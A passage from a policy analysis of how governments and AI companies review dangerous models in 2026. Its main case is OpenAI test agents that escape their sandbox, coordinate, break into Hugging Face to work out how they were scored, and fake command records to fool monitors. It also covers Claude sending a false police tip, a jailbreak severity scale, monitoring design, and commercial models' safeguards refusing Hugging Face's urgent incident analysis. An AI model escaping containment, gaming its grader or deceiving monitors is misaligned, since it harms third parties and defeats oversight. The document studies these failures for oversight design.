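For those 18 days, the Commerce Department and the White House acted as a review body. They were fast but lacked most of the other features of a good one. Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. If the bypass had worked since the launch, its exposure window lasted about three and a half days.

The suspension began informally, with executives telephoning officials they could reach. Amazon had its own commercial interests, as an investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models. The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. That is a capability threshold of sorts, but nobody has written it down, so developers can't test their models against it.

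It's also unclear what evidence the officials had. They had heard about Amazon's report, but Anthropic says that they gave it only verbal evidence on 12 June and that it had to work out which report they meant. Asked in July whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job, but didn't say whether CAISI had tested the bypass before Lutnick signed the letter. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already put similar questions to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard.

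Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials agreed on the restriction and President Trump then signed off. Kessler confirmed to the House committee that other departments did not formally review it. An ordinary export licence goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter doesn't have to. Skipping that review saved time, but it also meant other departments had no formal chance to ask about the evidence or the burden on defenders.

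In an open letter on 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions because they thought this harm was too great. Moussouris, who also signed, argues that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them sooner. While Fable 5 was offline, neither attackers nor defenders could use it, but attackers could switch to another model for anything as simple as the examples in Amazon's report.

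The government also had few orders to choose from. A licence requirement can keep a product from certain people, but Commerce couldn't use it to require a repair by Monday or to suspend only the affected feature. Anthropic could have offered such a measure itself. At launch it was already diverting almost all biology questions to a weaker model, and it might have done the same with security-related coding requests while it retrained the classifier. This would have annoyed many programmers for a couple of weeks but left everyone else with a working model. It is hard to say whether the company could have arranged this within 90 minutes or whether officials would have accepted it.

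Lifting the order caused the most trouble. Lutnick set no conditions for ending the controls, beyond a procedure for licence applications. The four House members asked what the criteria were, how long a decision would take and who would make it. Officials apparently began by demanding perfect safeguards and settled for one that stopped a single technique most of the time. If they had written down their conditions on 12 June, they could have tested the new classifier against them as soon as it was ready. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, presented the two weeks it took to reach partial approval as fast, which was probably true for an improvised negotiation.

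In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. In July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler answered another member's question by saying that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

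### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic published a set of commitments to the government, some of them extensions of work that it was already doing:

- Government evaluators get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. They also get the safeguards, so they can test both before release, and Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
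- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and hand over new safeguards for independent testing. It will share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- The company will set up teams for joint security research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

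Anthropic is also creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a programme on the platform HackerOne where researchers can submit them.

The promise to share safeguards for testing addresses a problem from June, when the two sides had to assemble their evidence after the model was offline. But the published commitments set no deadlines, so "quickly" could mean an hour or a week, and the dispute of 12 June was partly about whether Anthropic had moved fast enough. The commitments also don't bind the government, which can still send another letter without first consulting its own evaluators.

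### How the severity scale works

On 12 June, Anthropic and officials had no common way to describe how serious the bypass was. Anthropic called it narrow and minor, while officials called it a threat to national security. In early July, the company published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

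A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the reviewer judges | A low score means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many offensive tasks |
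| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at handling language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of expert prompting but produces first-rate exploits would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The reviewer should lower the capability gain score if the model mixes many wrong answers with the useful ones, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart.

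The scoring runs in this order:

1. The reviewer scores capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring ends and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, the reviewer scores the other axes and adds up all four. The total corresponds to a level.
3. That level is a minimum. Reviewers may raise it if they think that the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

Without the rule about zero gain, a famous prompt that works on every try but yields only textbook material could still get a high total from the other axes. The rule about the minimum deals with the opposite error, a rating that is too low. A clumsy jailbreak that works only once but reveals a critical, unknown flaw in widely used software would score low for breadth and ease, but a reviewer could raise its level because of that one output. A reviewer could also raise the level if nobody can fix the problem soon, or if the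 jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known weakness.

Anthropic's example ratings include both ends of the scale. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 to a database attack copied from common tutorials.

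Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that a huge number of programs contain. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. At that time, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into servers whose owners didn't know they were vulnerable. The capability gain would have been high, and so would the level. Today the baseline has changed because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same model output provides no capability gain and the scoring ends at CJS-0.

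### Would it have changed the decision in June?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would have scored zero for capability gain, because weaker models could do everything described in the report. It would have received a rating of CJS-0, and reviewers would not have assessed it further.

Suppose a government reviewer suspected that the same request would also work on harder code, and so gave the bypass the lowest score above zero for capability gain. The other axes would then count. Breadth could be considerable, because people can ask a model to fix any program. The request took little skill, although the researchers had to do some work by hand afterwards. Newspapers had printed the technique within days of the order, so it would get the full score for discoverability. A small disagreement about capability gain would therefore have moved the bypass from CJS-0 to perhaps the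 middle of the scale or higher.

This sensitivity is a defect, but it would also have shown the two sides what they disagreed about. They could have tested Fable 5 and several rival models on the same difficult code and compared the results within a day or two. The scale would have been most useful on 11 June, before anyone had made threats, as a reason to run that test.

The scale might not have changed the order. Lutnick's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence would get the models, which the scale doesn't measure. It also doesn't specify how a government should respond at each level. Anthropic has specified its own response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. For those, it would begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. CNAS recommends that the government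 match its response to the severity, with options that include patching the jailbreak, limiting access to users with verified identities, and, at the extreme, cutting off the public. A list like that, agreed in advance, would have given officials alternatives to asking for complete removal on 12 June.

### Who scores, and against what

The draft doesn't say who decides the final score. If the developer does, it will be judging its own product with a large financial interest in the result. The rule against lowering a level offers little protection, because a developer that scores capability gain as zero never reaches that step. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

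Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement with software vendors maintaining their own scoring system for software flaws, and would rather see a body such as the security non-profit OWASP run it. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. Agencies that don't sell models would then make the comparison with rival models, but they would also gain a great deal of influence over companies, and the government showed in June that other disputes can affect its judgement.

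The scale also ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber warns that most organisations won't adjust the ratings for this themselves. It points to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was the model for Anthropic's proposal. US federal agencies long used those scores to decide what to repair first, even though the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since replaced that approach with one that takes such circumstances into account. CNAS's alternative scale handles this somewhat better, since one of its axes distinguishes jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that still work throughout an agent's long task.

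The choice of baseline can decide how severe a jailbreak is rated. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with "existing widely available tools", including other AI models. Open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7 clearly count, but it's less clear whether to include what a rival's closed model can do once jailbroken. In July, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cost of a few hundred dollars or less. If a reviewer counted everything those jailbroken models could do as widely available, one company's poor safeguards would lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks in everyone else's products. A stricter baseline would include only what people can get without any bypass, which is how Anthropic made its comparison on 12 June.

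### A baseline that rises with every model

Even an honest reviewer with a clear baseline could watch the danger grow without ever recording a severe jailbreak. Suppose that jailbreaking each new model makes attackers 20% more effective than they would be with the other tools available at the time, and that reviewers consider this a small gain. A few months later, rivals and open-weight models have caught up, so the baseline has risen and the next model's gain over it is again only 20%. After five rounds, attackers are about 2.5 times as effective as at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49), and after ten rounds about 6 times, even though each jailbreak added only a small gain. The FDA's advice to compare each update with the original device guards against the same kind of drift.

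The capability gain score can drop to zero without the world becoming safer. In the Log4Shell example, the world did become safer, because by the time every scanner could detect the flaw, the owners of affected systems could also find and repair it. The score also drops to zero when a rival releases an equally capable model, but then attackers gain the ability immediately, while defenders may need months to repair the flaws the model finds.

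A moving baseline still makes sense for deciding whether to suspend a single model, because suspending one of several equally capable products protects few people. To judge whether the overall danger is still acceptable, the reviewer also needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on 1 January 2026. If a jailbreak scored zero against today's tools but high against the fixed baseline, that would be a poor reason to suspend one model but a good reason to speed up repairs to the software that all of these models can now attack.

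## OpenAI's capability thresholds and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

When US officials restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, they cited a level of ability that nobody had written down. OpenAI had published capability thresholds more than a year earlier, along with a procedure for when a model crosses one. The procedure depends on testing what each model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped one of these tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

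### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, while a Critical model could make a new kind possible. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Without human help, a Critical model can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new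 kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for a Critical model.

A review has up to six steps:

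1. Staff run automated tests. They choose in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold, and they test a version that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory experiments.
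3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

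The Safety Advisory Group has access to a great deal of information but no authority to give orders. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. Urgent cases can go through a fast track, but it has no deadline. So the board is the only check on the chief executive, and it depends on management for much of its information.

OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, conclude that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and still protect the public better than the rival does. Repeated small adjustments carry the same risk of drift as the moving baseline in Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

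### A six-month interval

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI promises to decide at least every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. This is weaker than a promise to repeat the tests. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if OpenAI considers the model similarly safe or safer.

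It promises to act sooner if it has reason to believe that its original case for a model's safety no longer holds. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. These triggers are sensible, but they work only if somebody notices the change and tells the people responsible for the report.

At the current pace, AI capabilities can change a lot between six-monthly checks. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If the best score had risen steadily over those eight months, it would have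 gained about 52 percentage points in six months.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because those scores come from different models and each new model gets its own review before release. The interval between checks matters more for models already in use, because attackers' other tools keep improving in the meantime.

The cyber ability of OpenAI's models has also risen quickly, from below High to Critical in less than 17 months. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cybersecurity risks, even without safeguards. On 7 August 2026, ten weeks after it published the six-month rule, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to its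 *Path to Astra*.

### How a test became an attack

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each requires an agent to exploit a specific software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave the tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a research model it never meant to release. To measure the models' full capabilities, it ran them without the safety classifiers that protect its public products and with fewer refusals. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They had no direct internet access but could get software packages through an internal service.

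The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. They used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, investigated the agents together with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

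The research model caused most of the damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in results published the same month. FAR.AI had tested whether users could get past the safeguards on a public product, but in this incident OpenAI itself had removed most of those safeguards.

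Nobody told the agents to attack another company. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got the flags, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how they got the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

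Training had made this behaviour more likely. Some models had learned to break into other parts of their environment when tools were broken or missing, and they received rewards when this solved the task. OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

The same technical report supplies most of these dates:

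| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use the package service to reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices both the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken control of the package service |
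| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

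The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were behind the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* points out that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

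It's debatable whether the research model had already reached the Critical threshold. Its agents found unknown flaws in two companies' systems and combined them into a new kind of attack without human direction, which is close to the second half of OpenAI's definition. But hundreds of agents worked together, using far more computation than OpenAI's products allow, and Hugging Face may not be as well protected as the targets OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI says Astra is the first model it has designated Critical.

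METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing the agents one at a time would therefore have underestimated what they could do together, even with all refusals disabled.

### Detection or decision?

If the exposure window opened on 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, detection took far longer than any other step. The alert that exposed them came eleven and a half days later, on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, and by the next day nobody could start a new one.

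The answer changes if the window opened on 26 May, when agents first used the package service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at around the same time, so detection took days at most. Stopping the tests for good then took about eight weeks. The longest part was therefore the time before the information reached someone who saw that there was a decision to make.

The alert of 27 June fits the second account better. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network. They had the main facts two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but advised that the run didn't need to stop. They may have taken the activity for part of the exercise, because a hacking test produces signs of hacking even when nothing is wrong.

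On 5 July, responders treated the problem as an ordinary security breach. They blocked the route the agents had used, removed shared passwords and rebuilt the service. The leaders of the response did not understand the importance of the messages between agents, although colleagues had seen them in May. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents were online again by another route.

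OpenAI's own models carried out an adaptive attack on a newly repaired defence. The repair held for less than two days, and for part of that time the tests weren't running. OpenAI might have learned safely that the repair could be broken by letting the agents attack the rebuilt service in an environment with no internet connection.

Even a few hours' delay was harmful on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems less than three hours after the alert, while the tests were still running.

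OpenAI's two accounts of the incident, published on 26 August, differ slightly about the missed signs. The company wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" in the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). "Should" is harder to disagree with, given what staff knew by 27 June.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

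OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings, and OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used roughly $400,000 worth.

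The review was independent but narrow. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. It did not cover the earlier events in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards or the company's response. So METR and Redwood could explain why the agents attacked but not why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner. The missed warnings of May and June are the most useful part of the case for anyone designing a review body, and the public account of them comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

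OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes otherwise. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. This is a weakness of voluntary access, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

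Public authorities may learn more, because they can demand internal records that a guest could only request. According to Axios, the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its documents. However, a legal inquiry will probably take much longer than six days.

### Safeguards that blocked the victim

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, using a system in which a language model picks out real threats from daily security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, first with the help of leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained many real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

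Hugging Face needed an open-weight model because the safer models refused to help, so it switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese model, which it could run on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen passwords in the log outside the company. Fasano and colleagues warned that the next version of this model could also help attackers.

These refusals were false positives during an emergency. A programmer interrupted by a classifier can usually wait or rephrase the question, but a company under attack urgently needs to know which passwords the intruder holds. The attackers did not have this problem because OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other companies to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves before they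 need it.

AI companies could help by vetting security teams in advance, because access to their models' cyber capabilities is most useful in the first hours of an incident, when there is no time to check who is asking. OpenAI already had a programme that gives approved defenders this access, and it added Hugging Face after the attack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had by then begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models.

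### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

In the weeks after the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and rebuilt its test environments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for the newest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at that point. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, adds that the company had paused internal work on Astra on 7 August until it could meet stricter security requirements. Some of that work had resumed by 18 August, but much had not.

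The most important change for continuous review is in monitoring. Before July, OpenAI used AI monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests from which the agents escaped. It now requires these monitors for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, it requires them whenever the model uses tools.

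The monitors work in stages, much like Anthropic's classifiers. A detector that uses little compute checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more. The investigators read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the alert is among the most severe, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

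Under the new rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the test continue on 27 June, rather than a reason to stop it. They could hardly have called the alert a false alarm, because they had already linked it to real, unauthorised activity. But the rule would have helped only if the alert had counted as severe. The alert came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI was still working out which behaviours require which response.

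OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have cut detection time from eleven and a half days to little more than two. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans in their chains of thought. But it rests on a test against an attack that OpenAI had already spent weeks studying, and the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against known attacks. The next group of agents may behave differently or write less about what they intend.

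The monitor also cannot assume that everything in an agent's record is true. METR found that in about 7% of the records, agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. They did this only in small, obvious trials, and METR did not see any agent succeed in altering the original records.

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. Anthropic's classifiers need far less, but they mostly have to recognise dangerous text, while OpenAI's monitors have to follow an agent through a long series of actions, each of which may look harmless by itself. Adding 20% to the cost of a large training run is expensive, and a company with tight margins or an impatient competitor would be tempted to monitor less.

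Taking an hour to raise an alert and decide how to respond may still be too slow. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face and were sharing the company's passwords 29 minutes later. OpenAI is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert quickly, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. False alarms should do less harm in internal tests than in a public product, since stopping a test delays some researchers but doesn't cut off any customers.

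OpenAI has changed its written framework more slowly than its practice. In April 2025, it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that level for Astra, it was still planning the revision, which it intended to cover training as well as release and to take more account of the environment in which a model runs. The existing version had already warned, fifteen months before the July incident, that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. OpenAI still had not made the test environment strong enough for the models inside it.

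### Claude and the false police tip

Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. On 9 October, Anthropic published a further account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI's agents had done the same on a larger scale.

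In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal overall impact, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Those two months make detection and notification the longest part of this case. OpenAI notified Hugging Face roughly a day after the alert that exposed its agents. The difference is probably partly due to the size of the incidents. The OpenAI agents caused an outage, set off several alarms and attacked a company with a security team. Haiku filled in a form, which looks normal in a log unless someone checks whether the website was real and whether the model had permission to use it.

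A capability threshold would not have helped either. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, and sending a false tip takes no special skill. The model could send it because it had a live internet connection during a test. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents models from sending tips this way but makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic could not recall the tip, so with a faster review the police could only have learned sooner that it was false.

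## How flaws and incidents reach the people who can act on them

The Philadelphia police had little chance of knowing that an AI model had written their tip until Anthropic told them. When an outside researcher finds a jailbreak, the details also need to reach the company that can fix it and every other company whose models it works on. Researchers make these reports voluntarily. The law requires AI companies to report some incidents, but mostly those that have already caused harm.

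### How CERT/CC coordinates software flaws

Software companies faced the same problem decades ago. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between the people who find software flaws and the companies that can repair them since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC describes how a case usually runs:

1. A researcher reports a flaw and asks for help.
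2. Staff check the report. They can decline it, for example because the flaw is minor or they lack time.
3. They contact the vendor, and help it warn other companies that build on the affected product.
4. They set an embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. It typically ends 45 days after the first attempt to contact the vendor.
5. The vendor develops and tests a patch, with CERT/CC's help if necessary, and gives it privately to the other affected companies where possible.
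6. CERT/CC publishes an advisory. The vendor and the researcher usually see a draft one or two weeks earlier.

Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff publish a flaw after 45 days even if no patch exists. They may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. They think 45 days is a tough deadline for a large organisation, but they reject indefinite secrecy because researchers who see no responsible way to publish often publish anyway to force the vendor to act.

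The deadline prevents a vendor from keeping a flaw secret by ignoring the report. A vendor that disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment can have its own statement published too. The researcher can still disclose the flaw at any time.

### What is missing for jailbreaks

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave argued in August 2026 that jailbreaks have no comparable system. Many developers offer no official channel for reporting them, and Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude them from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

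Researchers also take a legal risk, since trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies. Companies often promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks.

Where reporting channels exist, most require researchers to sign a broad non-disclosure agreement. Under the older norms of software security, a researcher kept a flaw from the public for a few months but could privately tell other affected companies during that time. The agreements for jailbreaks have no end date, and it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed one may warn a second company about the same attack.

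Developers then grade the reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria. A company that advertises how well its model resisted testers has a reason to score a successful attack low. It may also have a reason not to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a danger could later help people sue the developer for negligence. They don't show that this explains any particular failure to reply, and SpaceXAI may have had nobody reading the inbox.

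Both authors find jailbreaks professionally, so they see the system from the reporter's side. Google leaves jailbreaks out of its reward programme because, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it doesn't consider such a programme the right format for problems with a model's content, and asks people to use the reporting buttons in its products. It has also argued that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

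Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found. They also tried Google's buttons, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. The user gets no confirmation that anyone has read the report.

A company can retrain a classifier now, even if Google is right that the underlying weakness will take years to fix, and it needs reports to know what to train on. Google's objection to a reward programme is a weak argument against a monitored inbox, which a company can run without paying anyone who reports.

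### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

A bounty programme pays outsiders for the flaws they report. OpenAI and Anthropic both run one for universal jailbreaks in biology. In July 2026, OpenAI made its programme permanent and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026). After the dispute with the government in June, Anthropic opened a separate programme for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities.

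| Programme | Who can take part | Top reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that the nondisclosure agreements are broad. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which preceded the permanent version, put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them.

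Anthropic has different rules for flaws it finds in other people's software. It aims to share the details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. A biology jailbreak is more dangerous than most software flaws, which is a good reason to keep its prompts and answers secret, but a much weaker reason to hide that it existed or how long the repair took.

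The Fable 5 programme shows that an AI company can accept more open terms. It lets researchers send the same jailbreak to other affected companies and publish their findings once they have settled the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open here because of outside pressure, not because the risk was different. The timing fits this explanation, although the greater danger of leaks in biology could explain part of the contrast.

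They overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Its general bounty programme excludes jailbreaks but lists an email address for reporting them. Neither option is a complete answer, because the form doesn't cover chemical or nuclear weapons, and SpaceXAI also offered an email address.

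In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme for reporting safety problems. It includes prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, but leaves jailbreaks to the company's private programmes. Researchers therefore have to classify a flaw before they know where to report it.

### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

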